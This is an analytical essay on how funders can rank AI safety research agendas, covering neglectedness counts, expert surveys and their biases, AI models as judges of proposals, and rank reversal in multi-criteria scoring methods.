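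Counting money gives a third result. Manifund's estimate of AI safety giving, which includes policy work, more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, whereas Arb's team think the field grows by about 20% a year. A funder who counts dollars would therefore conclude that AI safety became about a third as neglected in a year, while one who counts people would see little change. When the inputs disagree, 80,000 Hours recommends using the one that makes the problem look most crowded, since most of the resources are probably there.

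The underlying records need checking too. A commenter from AE Studio, a software company that does alignment research, found that Arb's entry on its work gave invented titles for three real links and cited a critique that didn't exist. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers. Neither is likely to work on it full time, so counting names would give a poor estimate of staff.

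Whether to count company research depends on how the funder estimates tractability. Suppose 50 grant-funded researchers and 500 equally useful company staff work on an agenda. Doubling the grant-funded group adds only 9% to the total. With logarithmic returns, this produces about an eighth as much progress as doubling the total. A funder can therefore count either 50 people or 550, but has to use the same number for neglectedness and tractability. Using 50 for neglectedness but estimating tractability from a doubling of all 550 makes the score about eight times too high.

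Some work helps with a problem by accident. 80,000 Hours thinks, for example, that most progress against ageing comes from biomedical research with other aims. It used to include such indirect effort when scoring neglectedness, but *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that this proved impractical. It now counts only deliberate effort and lowers the tractability score where others have already tried the promising ideas. An alignment funder using this method would leave ordinary product engineering out of the count and expect less from a grant that overlaps with it.

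Planned funding can matter more than past spending. If another funder is about to give C an extra $3 million a year, C's spending will rise from $1 million to $4 million and its score will fall from 3 to about 0.75, taking it from first place to last. Arb's review covers work up to 30 November 2025, so its counts don't reflect the $160 million that Coefficient has since promised Resolution. Calling the other large funders might improve a neglectedness score more than spending another month counting papers.

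### Funding what others neglect

Arb describes AE Studio's "neglected approaches" programme as a search for good but overlooked ideas that researchers can test by experiment. The company works with theorists who could use engineering help and builds prototypes of their ideas.

The argument for this is strongest if nobody knows which agenda will work. UK AISI thinks researchers favour problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to study, and neglect others even when the whole system's safety depends on them. A first test of an untried idea can also be cheap, and it may show that the idea is more tractable than anyone thought. The argument can apply to crowded problems too because, as the title of one essay puts it, *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*.

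But people may have ignored an idea for good reasons. *Against neglectedness* argues that even a shallow look at a cause is much better evidence than its neglect. Overlooked ideas can also be dangerous. One proposal on AE Studio's list would train AI systems on signals from people's brains, and a critic objected that this would encourage a system to pursue the signal itself.

The formula needs care with neglected ideas, because spending on them is close to zero. Suppose an idea receives $50,000 a year, and doubling that would gain 0.2 units. It scores 4 per million dollars and beats every agenda in the table, but the score applies only to about the next $50,000. 80,000 Hours assumes that even an obscure problem gets at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise. On that assumption, the idea scores 0.2 and comes last. Neglect therefore justifies many small first grants,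 but not a large one until somebody has looked into why the idea was neglected.

### Drawing up a fair list

A funder should finalize the list of agendas before anyone sees a score, and shouldn't leave writing it to people who hope to receive the money. Each agenda should be something a grant could pay for on its own. The agendas should also be roughly similar in size, so a funder who splits one should try splitting the others of that size.

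The funder should define in writing what each agenda covers, and use the same definition when judging its importance, tractability and neglectedness. If a team works on two agendas, the funder should split the team's budget between them so that the total matches what the team actually spends. The funder should also date the count, note whether it includes company staff, and list promised money separately.

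UK AISI suggests organising the field around sketches of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Each entry would be a claim that researchers must establish for the argument to work. Unlike a grouping of existing papers, this list would include claims that nobody is working on. It works less well for research that doesn't yet fit into any such argument, so it also needs an open entry for other proposals. UK AISI's own call invited projects outside the problems it had outlined.

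Finally, the funder should prepare a coarse list and a fine one and give them to different people. Telling everyone that the categories are arbitrary is unlikely to be enough, given what Xing and colleagues found. If an agenda does well on one list and badly on the other, as agenda A does, the funder should find out which part of it its money would support.

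## Asking experts for scores

Once the list is settled, the funder needs scores for importance and tractability, which have to come from people's judgment. The most ambitious attempt to collect such scores is a survey that O'Brien and colleagues ran for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They believe it was the first to rank technical research areas across the whole field.

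### The IAPS survey

O'Brien's team divided the field into 20 categories and 105 areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025 it invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written the papers it used as examples of each area, and 53 responded. Respondents chose the categories closest to their own expertise and rated the areas inside them, skipping any they didn't know well. They gave 546 assessments, about five per area.

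Respondents rated how far they agreed with two statements about each area. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's "core challenges" and "implementing the resulting solutions" would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that spending about $10 million more on the area within two years would bring clear progress, of a kind that can be measured, on the problems underlying it. Respondents could answer from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") or say they didn't know.

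The team averaged the answers for each area and multiplied the average for importance by the average for tractability. They called the product "promise", and its maximum is 25. They left out 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question, so the ranking covers 76. These came top:

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
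| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing whether models deceive, scheme, manipulate people or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Evaluations of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Six of the top ten areas concern evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Theoretical areas ranked much lower, with formal verification of AI systems at 54th and embedded agency, a central topic in agent foundations, at 59th. Debate came 32nd. A funder who had asked for a single score for interpretability would have missed the gap between checking and applying interpretability methods, which came 13th, and analysing a network's features and circuits, which came 60th.

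O'Brien and colleagues also list nine areas, six of them in security, that respondents thought important but harder to make progress on. The gap between average importance and tractability scores was widest for access control (4.75 versus 2.75), which covers the interfaces through which people and programs can reach a model's internal parameters. The team thinks such work probably needs programmes that cost more than $10 million and run for several years.

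The headline list of 15 "most promising" areas wrongly includes two. Areas on the list are supposed to average at least 4 on both questions, but safety in interactions among several AI agents scored 3.86 for tractability, and the study of how language models reason scored 3.50. The second also appears among the nine hard areas. Applying the rule to the full results replaces these two with the areas ranked 16th and 19th, which are communication protocols for AI agents and pluralistic value alignment, which tries to accommodate several value systems at once. A funder who used the published list as a shortlist would miss both.

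### What the answers measure

O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask respondents about neglectedness. This may matter less than it seems, because they defined tractability as what $10 million would achieve, which depends partly on how much others already spend. But respondents could account for that spending only if they knew roughly how large it was, and few people do.

The importance statement sets a threshold, and the score records how strongly people agree that an area passes it. Work that might prevent an accident with 150 deaths and work that might prevent human extinction can both get a 5. A funder who mainly fears extinction learns little from such a score. A 5 also doesn't mean five times as much good as a 1, so promise is not an estimate of marginal cost-effectiveness.

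The tractability statement requires progress to be measurable within two years, which favours evaluations because their product is a measurement. O'Brien and colleagues took the results as a sign that experts prefer practical work to theory. They may be right, but an expert who expected theory to produce useful results in ten years still had to give it a lower tractability score. The team acknowledges that its time limit and budget put long-term research at a disadvantage.

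People chose which fields to rate, so they knew their subjects, but different people rated different areas. If specialists in evaluations mark more generously than specialists in hardware security, evaluations will rank higher even if the two groups agree on all the facts. The responses were anonymous, so the team couldn't check whether people favoured their own research. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions, which the team calls a strong signal for funders. The signal seems weaker than that, because people rarely work for years on a subject they don't think is worth funding.

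The ranking left out whole fields, including every area under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability, because too few respondents rated them. Few ratings can mean that few people work on an area, so requiring at least three ratings may remove neglected areas before anyone compares them. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that weren't on the list.

The top-ranked area had only three importance ratings, all 5s. One respondent worried that research on emerging abilities would help developers build more dangerous models, which could offset its safety benefits, but the form had no way to score harm.

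An average can also hide a split. Respondents disagreed more about verifiable and robust AI architectures, an approach close to formal guarantees, than about any other area. The twelve people who rated it gave it an average of 3.92 for importance, which looks like mild approval, but some of them must have given it a 1 or a 2. A funder needs to know whether everyone finds an agenda fairly useful or most experts think it essential and a few think it worthless.

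O'Brien and colleagues got fewer responses than they had hoped for and ask readers to treat the results as directional. They also warn that the many machine-learning academics in the sample may have raised the scores of topics popular in their field.

### Asking the same person twice

Two small experiments by Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute cast doubt on whether each expert even has a stable opinion to report.

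For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Sempere asked six researchers from the effective altruism community to value 15 pieces of research, ranging from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The researchers used an app to compare two pieces at a time, estimating how many times as valuable one was as the other. Each person spent an hour or two doing this.

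The six raters put the pieces in a fairly similar order but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable some were than others. Fin Moorhouse's estimates implied that the best piece was about 130,000 times as valuable as the worst, while Gavin Leech's implied a ratio of about four trillion. Marginal cost-effectiveness depends on ratios, so two raters who agree on a ranking could still want to divide a budget very differently.

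Individuals also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin rated one piece twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. Together those answers imply that the first piece is 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but Yagudin rated it only 33 times as valuable when comparing the two directly.

Sempere then ran a similar experiment on AI safety grants, described in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022). He asked six researchers, four of them from the first experiment, to estimate how valuable nine grants had turned out to be relative to one another, counting only what wouldn't have happened without the money. They used the same app, but gave ranges instead of single numbers. Five also used a second method. They compared each grant with a reference grant of the same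 type, then compared the reference grants with a year's work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

If people had settled views, the two methods should have given similar answers, but in 19 of 45 cases one person's two 90% ranges for the same grant didn't overlap. This happened for six of the nine grants with one researcher and for only one with another. Part of the problem was that the ranges were too narrow, perhaps because Sempere hadn't made clear whether to estimate a grant's actual or expected value. A funder who had used only one method would have missed these inconsistencies.

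About a month later, the group discussed the grants for an hour and made new estimates, which mostly agreed. For example, all six ranges overlapped for a grant to Oxford University for research on the politics of AI, though only between 48 and 54. Overlap is a lenient test of agreement here, since one range ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and another included negative values. Sempere considers the convergence a weak sign of accuracy because social pressure could also have produced it.

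The exercise took 20 to 40 hours of people's time, or roughly three to five hours per grant. For important decisions Sempere recommends writing out the path from a grant to its effects. He tried this on the Oxford group, assuming:

- a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030
- a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain
- a 90% chance that DeepMind would be the builder
- a rise of five percentage points in the chance of a good outcome, thanks to the group's work

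He reported a reduction in existential risk of about 0.08%, but multiplying his figures gives 0.16%. When he replaced the figures with ranges, he got 0.52%. An explicit estimate like this may be no more accurate than a gut feeling, but other people can find the mistakes in it.

### Biases in expert ratings

Noise of this kind might average out over enough raters. A bias that raters share will not.

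The most obvious problem with asking experts for scores is self-interest, since the people who know a field best usually hope it gets money. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied how much this matters at the US National Institutes of Health, where committees of scientists review grant applications. To measure quality independently of who got funded, she used publications and citations that came from the preliminary data in each application, because researchers often publish that work even when they don't get the grant. According to Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased*, each additional permanent committee member who worked on related research raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3%. But reviewers were also better at telling good projects from bad ones in their own area. The benefits of expertise were at least as large as the harm from bias, and Li concluded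 that bringing in impartial reviewers could make decisions worse.

Li studied individual applications, and people who rate a whole agenda anonymously may behave differently. The evidence from Sempere's first experiment is mixed. Linch Zhang gave a high value to one of his own forum posts that others thought less of, but he rated another of his pieces lower than most of the group did.

Experts may also mark down new ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Riedl and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to medical research proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. Proposals close to the evaluator's own expertise also got lower scores, which is the opposite of the favouritism Li found. One possible explanation is that specialists notice more flaws when they score alone but defend their field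 on a committee.

AI safety researchers may not share this distaste for novelty. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten of them score AI-written proposals. In the 92 pairs with the clearest preferences, the researchers tended to choose the proposal that AI judges considered more novel and less tractable. But the proposals were for four-month projects, and a new idea for a short project is much easier to accept than an unfamiliar agenda.

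Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number or opinion one has just seen. In a classic demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that always stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. An organiser can easily anchor experts by accident. Before the grants experiment, Sempere gave participants a briefing that included opinions as well as facts, and some of them complained. He later said he would put the opinions in a separate document, for people to read after making their own judgments.

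The halo effect makes scores on separate criteria less independent than they look. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after noticing that army officers who thought well of a man's intelligence also tended to rate his physique and character highly. Someone excited about an agenda may likewise rate it as both important and tractable, and multiplying the two scores then counts that excitement twice. Respondents to the IAPS survey rated an area's importance and tractability one right after the other, which makes a halo effect more likely.

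The weight experts give each criterion should also depend on which agendas are on the list. Suppose the worst agenda on each criterion scores 0 and the best scores 100, and the experts give importance a weight of 60 and tractability a weight of 40. The funder then removes the least important agendas, and the rest cover only a quarter of the original range of importance. Rescaling stretches that quarter across the full 0 to 100 scale, so the weight on importance should fall from 60 to 15.

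People adjust much less than that. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the range in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* and found that the weights changed less than theory requires with both methods they tested. *Benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* (2009) reports their average result as 0.34 on an index where 0 is no adjustment and 1 is perfect adjustment. With a third of the required adjustment, the weight in the example would fall only to 45, and importance would still outweigh tractability even though the remaining agendas barely differ in importance.

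Asking "how important is this criterion?" is a particularly bad way to get weights. Fischer (1995) found that people who answered such direct questions ignored how much the options differed on each criterion. It is better to ask experts how much they value the swing from the least to the most important agenda on the list, compared with the swing from the least to the most tractable. The funder should still ask again whenever the list changes.

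### What makes ratings more reliable

The best test of remedies in this field comes from Baig and colleagues, who mainly wanted to find out whether AI models can judge safety research and needed good human judgments for comparison. Four researchers independently scored each group of three proposals. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Because the two pairs held separate discussions, social pressure between partners couldn't raise the figure.

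| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was about at chance level before and after it when judgments at all levels of confidence were counted together. Only researchers who felt strongly confident after talking did clearly better, and they supplied fewer than one in five of the comparisons. Averaging the confident scores from before the discussion with the partner's scores made no difference. Among confident judgments after discussion, counting only proposals scored at least two points apart raised agreement to 83%, but left just 18 pairs. These results give reason to doubt that the convergence in Sempere's group after its discussion meant much, since nobody compared the group's estimates with those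 of outsiders.

Two pairs of researchers can agree on scores that are wrong. But a funder can hardly rely on scores that a second panel would contradict half the time.

A common recommendation is to anchor the scale with concrete examples. Baig and colleagues told their researchers that a 1 meant work comparable to typical language model output and a 5 meant work comparable to a proposal from a full-time safety researcher. Agreement before discussion was still only 53%. The study had no group that used an unanchored scale, so we can't tell whether the descriptions helped a little or not at all. When experts assess an agenda, it would probably be better to ask them for a quantity, such as the share of the problem that another $1 million would solve, and to give them a familiar past project for comparison.

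The team also used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements from the discussions by their main cause. In 17% someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work, both of which conversation can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would still work in new settings, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. Funders shouldn't want an hour's conversation to remove these last two kinds of disagreement. It is more useful to record the expectation that divides the experts, since a cheap experiment might settle it.

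This suggests that experts should first read a factual briefing, then write down their own estimates and confidence before hearing anyone else's. They should rate every agenda on importance before starting on tractability, so that a high rating for an agenda's importance is less likely to inflate its tractability rating. After the discussion they should revise their scores privately, and the funder should keep both versions.

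Using raters from outside the field partly corrects for self-interest. Li's results count against relying on them alone, and Baig and colleagues recommend keeping raters closer to their own specialities. A funder could instead have specialists judge tractability, where detailed knowledge matters most, and have a mixed panel compare importance. The funder could also ask everyone to rate the same two or three reference agendas as well as their own. If the hardware specialists scored those agendas lower than everyone else did, the funder would know to treat their other scores as harsh. The IAPS survey had no such common items.

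Calibration questions are another way to tell raters apart. The organiser asks experts questions from their field whose answers are known, or soon will be, and gives more weight to those who answer well and with appropriate confidence. Risk analysts have used the mathematician Roger Cooke's version for decades. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is one source of questions for alignment, with 1,585 pairs of research ideas and evidence of which idea in each pair worked better. The weakness of such questions is that they concern results that arrive quickly, and someone who can predict which method will do better on a benchmark may have no special insight into superintelligence.

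### AI systems as judges

If human experts are slow, expensive and inconsistent, a funder might ask an AI system for scores instead. AI systems are already good at deciding which experiment to run next, which is one part of the job.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended problems from AI research, including how to train language models and how to align them against hostile prompts. The models only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, so the models' programming skill did not affect their scores. On each problem, the study compared each model with the best attempt by a human expert. The 24 experts used the same coding agent and had the same limit of 40 hours on one graphics processor.

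The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has improved much more slowly.

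The models' success came mostly from tuning and combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model examine 540 final submissions and found none with a component new to the literature, though the human submissions had none either. In the transcripts they reviewed, models were worse than the best experts at noticing when an improvement was small enough to be luck.

A funder's problem differs from these in two ways. First, Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a problem to solve, and say they didn't test the ability to choose problems worth solving. Second, the models could check their progress against a clear score, but alignment agendas have no agreed scoring rule. When the team hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, the two models it tried became roughly half as efficient, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. These results therefore support using AI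 to plan experiments within a project, but they are little help in deciding which agenda to fund.

Baig and colleagues studied judgments closer to a funder's. They asked models which of two safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer, using the 92 pairs with clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. The team estimates that a human researcher would score 77%. They did not test Opus 5.5.

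The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgments, whereas the models couldn't. The 77% also applies only to pairs on which one researcher had a strong and confident preference. On ordinary pairs, before any discussion, the researchers agreed with one another barely more often than chance.

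The models also had biases. Some changed their stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points when the team swapped the order of the two proposals. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the team hid the question, five leading models did 17 points better, on average, on pairs of proposals that shared one. The models' overall preferences closely followed their own ratings of importance, but those ratings predicted the researchers' preferences poorly.

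Training can improve AI judges where there are past results to learn from. The system that Wen and colleagues trained on 6,000 pairs of research ideas picked the better idea in 64.4% of language-processing pairs, well ahead of human experts. A later project, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), trained much smaller models for the same task on 11,488 pairs assembled from benchmark results. Alignment has few such results, and they come from the agendas that are easiest to test.

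*Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) used journals' publication decisions instead. Eleven leading models barely beat chance at rating research pitches in management, and training models on those decisions made them much better at it. A funder could train a model on its own past grants in the same way, but the model would learn the funder's preferences, including any prejudice against unfamiliar agendas.

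For now, AI systems look more useful for preparing the panel than for replacing it. They could check whether an expert's comments match what a proposal says and search for earlier work the expert has missed. Misread proposals and missed work caused about a quarter of the disagreements among the safety researchers, and catching these errors in advance would leave more time to discuss the questions on which experts really differ.

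## Combining the scores without reversing the ranking

After asking experts, a funder has several numbers for each agenda and must combine them into one score. The method of combining them can matter as much as the numbers themselves. By marginal cost-effectiveness, the invented agendas A, B and C scored 1, 2 and 3 units of good per extra million dollars, so C came first. If the funder instead rescales each of the three factors so that the best agenda on the list gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then adds the results, A gets 2.00, B 1.44 and C 1.33, reversing the ranking.

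### Adding and multiplying

There are two common ways to combine criterion scores. For a weighted sum, the funder multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds:

weighted sum = (w₁ × s₁) + (w₂ × s₂) + …

For a weighted product, the funder raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies:

weighted product = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × …

Nobody can sensibly add dollars to percentages, so a weighted sum usually needs normalization first, which means putting all the criteria on a common scale. *Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Chemical and Process Engineering* (2024) lists several formulas for this, including:

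- min-max: (score − lowest score on the list) / (highest − lowest)
- max: score / highest score on the list
- sum: score / total of all the scores on the list

All three normalization methods depend on which other options are on the list. Tofallis (2014) warns in *Add or Multiply?* that the choice between them can lead to markedly different rankings. Multiplying avoids the problem because it needs no normalization. If a funder switches from dollars to pounds, every agenda's product changes by the same factor, so the order stays the same.

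Adding scores also lets a strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on another, a property that Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, calls compensatory. An agenda that no amount of money could advance still gets points for importance. Multiplying the scores gives it zero, which is the right result.

*Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks* (Ishizaka and Siraj, 2020) points out that multiplying scores has the drawback of favouring balance. Someone who likes apples and pears equally should prefer 15 apples and one pear to five apples and four pears, but the products are 15 and 20, so multiplying picks the smaller bag. This is a good objection for fruit, where the total matters, but it doesn't apply to the ITN formula. There, multiplying the good done by solving a whole problem by the share that gets solved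 gives the good actually done.

The formula also can't accommodate weights. If a funder who cares most about importance gives it an exponent of 2, an agenda that is twice as important counts as four times as good. Equal weights in a sum aren't neutral either. Danielson reports that many analysts once thought them good enough, but later simulations found them generally worse than weights based on a simple ranking of the criteria.

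### A hopeless agenda that changes the winner

Normalization can cause a rank reversal, in which adding or removing a third option swaps two others. Suppose experts score three agendas out of 10 for importance and tractability, and the funder gives each criterion a weight of 1. Someone then proposes a fourth agenda, U, which the experts think is unimportant and impossible to make progress on.

| Agenda | Importance | Tractability | Min-max sum without U | Min-max sum with U | Product of raw scores |
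|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 5 | 1.60 | 1.71 | 40 |
| Q | 6 | 7 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 42 |
| S | 2 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 4 |
| U | 3 | 0 | – | 0.17 | 0 |

Adding U to the list puts P in the lead instead of Q, even though no expert has changed a score and nobody is going to fund U.

P is two points ahead on importance and Q is two points ahead on tractability, so their order depends on how much a point is worth on each scale. Importance scores run from 2 to 8 with or without U, so each point is worth a sixth. Without U, tractability scores run from 2 to 7, so each point is worth a fifth and Q's advantage counts for more. Adding U extends the tractability range down to 0, so each point is worth only a seventh and P's advantage counts for more. The raw products don't change, because they don't depend on the range.

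In theory, the funder should have raised the weight on tractability from 1 to 1.4 when U arrived, because the range of tractability scores grew from five points to seven. Q would then have stayed ahead of P, 2.07 to 2.00. If the funder had made only a third of that adjustment, the average in von Nitzsch and Weber's study, the weight would have risen to 1.13 and P would still have led, 1.81 to 1.80.

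Reversals don't happen every time the list changes. *PEJWAK* (2026), which proposes a new scoring method, includes a test in which removing any option moved at least one end of a scale, yet five of the removals left the order unchanged. But a funder can't tell from the final ranking whether changing the list would change the order.

### Four decades of argument

The argument about rank reversal began with the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), a popular scoring method that Thomas Saaty developed. Its users compare two options at a time and say how many times better one is than the other on each criterion, much as Sempere's researchers did with papers and grants. The method turns these comparisons into scores, scales each criterion's scores to add up to 1, and combines them into a weighted sum for each option.

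In 1983, Belton and Gear showed that adding an option nearly identical to an existing one could change the order of the original options. Ishizaka and Siraj give a similar example with three equally weighted criteria. Option X scores 1, 9 and 8, option Y scores 9, 1 and 9, and option Z scores 1 on everything. When they divide each score by the total for its criterion, Y beats X by 0.47 to 0.45. They then add an exact copy of Y, and X beats Y by 0.37 to 0.29. The copy raises the total on the first criterion from 11 to 20, so Y's 9 there loses almost half its value. The total on the second criterion, where X scores 9, rises only from 11 to 12.

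A funder can easily create a copy by accident, for instance by listing the same research under two names or splitting an agenda into halves that get the same scores.

Belton and Gear suggested dividing each score by the best score on its criterion instead of by the total. A copy then does no harm, because it can't beat the best score. In the funder's example, Q would lead P by 1.75 to 1.71, with or without U. But Saaty and Vargas replied in 1984 with a counterexample in which the new option set a new best score. Similarly, if the funder added an easy but nearly useless agenda with 1 for importance and 9 for tractability, P would lead Q by 1.56 to 1.53. Belton and Gear answered that the weights should change along with the options. Ishizaka and Siraj object that this conflicts with AHP's principle that weights don't depend on the options.

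Saaty and Vargas also defended reversals. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) summarises their view that a change in the options may legitimately change the context of the decision. In the best-known illustration, a woman in a small town likes two hats equally. When the shop assistant finds a second copy of one, the woman buys the other because she doesn't want to meet someone in the same hat.

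The story shows that some reversals are reasonable, but it doesn't justify reversing P and Q. The extra hat gives the woman a reason to change her mind, whereas the funder learns nothing about P or Q from U. A formula that rescales every list the same way can reverse a ranking whether or not there is a good reason to. If an agenda's value really depends on which others get funded, the funder should include that in the estimate of its value, where colleagues can challenge it.

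Comparisons that contradict one another can also reverse a ranking. In another of Ishizaka and Siraj's examples, a user says that option *b* is twice as good as option *a*, and that *a* is four times as good as option *e*, but that *b* is only as good as *e*. AHP ranks *a* first, by 0.34 to 0.31, despite the user's direct preference for *b*. When Ishizaka and Siraj remove *e*, *b* comes first, by 0.42 to 0.34. The comparisons passed AHP's usual consistency check. Sempere's researchers contradicted themselves in much the same way, and no choice of scale would fix that.

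Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, set out five types of reversal that analysts have described:

1. Adding or removing an irrelevant option changes the order of the others.
2. Replacing a losing option with a worse one changes the winner.
3. Adding or removing an irrelevant option makes the preferences circular, so that one option beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.
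4. Ranking the options in smaller groups gives results that conflict with the overall ranking.
5. Removing a criterion on which every option scores the same changes the order.

The funder's example contains at least three of these types. Adding U produces the first. Without U, lowering S's tractability from 2 to 0 produces the second, because P then takes the lead. The fourth appears when the funder compares only P and Q. Each is best on one criterion and worst on the other, so they tie at 1, although Q beats P when S is on the list.

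To find out how common such problems are, Cabral and colleagues reproduced 27 worked examples of 20 published methods, mostly examples that the methods' inventors had chosen to showcase them. The winner stayed the same in 26 examples when the team made one of the losing options somewhat worse. Comparing the options in pairs gave no circular preferences in 23, but the pairwise results matched the full ranking in only 14. These results are fairly reassuring for picking a single winner, though the test of the winner didn't involve adding new options. A funder who wants to support the top ten agendas on a list of 70 has more reason to worry, because the order needs to be right around tenth place.

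These failures are a problem for a funder, who is asking which grant would do more good. That question has an answer even if nobody knows it. Some analysts don't regard the failures as faults, because they think a decision method helps people form preferences and doesn't uncover a true ranking. On their view, an unstable order only shows that the data can't settle the matter. That may be right for choices that depend only on taste.

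### Fixing the ends of the scale

The simplest cure is to choose the ends of each scale before looking at the list. Min-max scaling then becomes

(score − L) / (H − L),

where L and H are fixed anchors instead of the lowest and highest scores. Engineers have used this version, for example in *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (2024). If the anchors and the weights stay the same, nothing in the formula depends on the other options, so adding or removing one can't swap the rest. *PEJWAK* states the condition formally.

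With anchors of 0 and 10 on both criteria, P and Q each score 1.3, with or without U. Their raw scores both add up to 13, so with equal weights, each lead came from the scaling rather than from the experts' scores.

A ranking with fixed anchors is stable but can still be wrong. If the funder anchors tractability at 0 and 8 and leaves importance at 0 and 10, Q leads P by 1.48 to 1.43. Swapping the two sets of anchors puts P ahead by 1.50 to 1.45. *Managing Critical Rank Reversals in TOPSIS* (Shih, Shyur and Hu, 2026) makes this criticism of SPOTIS, a method that prevents reversals by using fixed reference points but whose results may depend heavily on which points the user picks. Anchors work like weights, and a funder should have to justify them in the same way. Even with the most carefully chosen anchors, the sum that put A ahead of C would still be a bad guide to cost-effectiveness.

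The position of zero matters more when a funder makes several grants. *On the Choice of Baselines in Multiattribute Portfolio Analysis* (Clemen and Smith, 2009) considers a fictional consulting firm choosing among eight software projects with 2,500 days of programmers' time. A standard analysis gives the worst project on each criterion a zero, adds up the scores and picks the set with the highest total. Rejected projects also score zero, as if rejecting a project lost the firm $13,750, the worst financial result on the list, and were as risky as doing the riskiest project. When Clemen and Smith gave rejection a realistic score, a larger project replaced two small ones in the best set. They found the same mistake in published work on hospital budgets and telecommunications.

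*Measurement issues in the evaluation of projects in a project portfolio* (Morton, 2015) shows that this mistake can also cause a rank reversal. A medical research institute has £200,000. It can spend all of it on a project that would save 6,000 lives and have excellent scientific impact, or split it between two projects that would each save 4,000 lives and have good impact. The least effective project on the list would save 3,000 lives, so the standard method gives 3,000 a score of zero. The large project then scores 1 for lives saved, while the two smaller ones score a third each, or two thirds in total, even though together they would save 2,000 more lives. The pair and the large project tie on scientific impact, so the large project looks better overall. Adding a poor project that would save 1,000 lives moves the zero point to 1,000. The smaller projects then score three fifths each,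 and the pair ranks above the large project.

For an alignment funder, a score of zero should represent the outcome without the grant. If zero is instead set by the worst agenda on the list, a useful agenda can look worthless just because it ranks last.

### What multiplication doesn't cure

Multiplying scores removes the need to normalize them, but it works only if zero on each scale means none. Dollars and lives saved meet this condition. They are ratio scales, where the unit can change but the zero can't, so 20 is twice as much as 10 in any unit. Celsius is an interval scale, with equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. An ordinal scale, such as first, second and third place, shows only the order.

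Moving the zero can change which product is larger. If the experts had scored tractability from 2 to 12 instead of from 0 to 10, every score would be two points higher. P's product would be 8 × 7 = 56 and Q's would be 6 × 9 = 54, so P would win. Min-max scaling also moves the zero, so multiplying doesn't help a funder who has already normalized the scores that way. Without U, Q's product would be 0.67 and P's 0.60, but including U would raise P's to 0.71, above Q's. Morton shows that products have this problem in general. Changing only the units doesn't affect the ranking.

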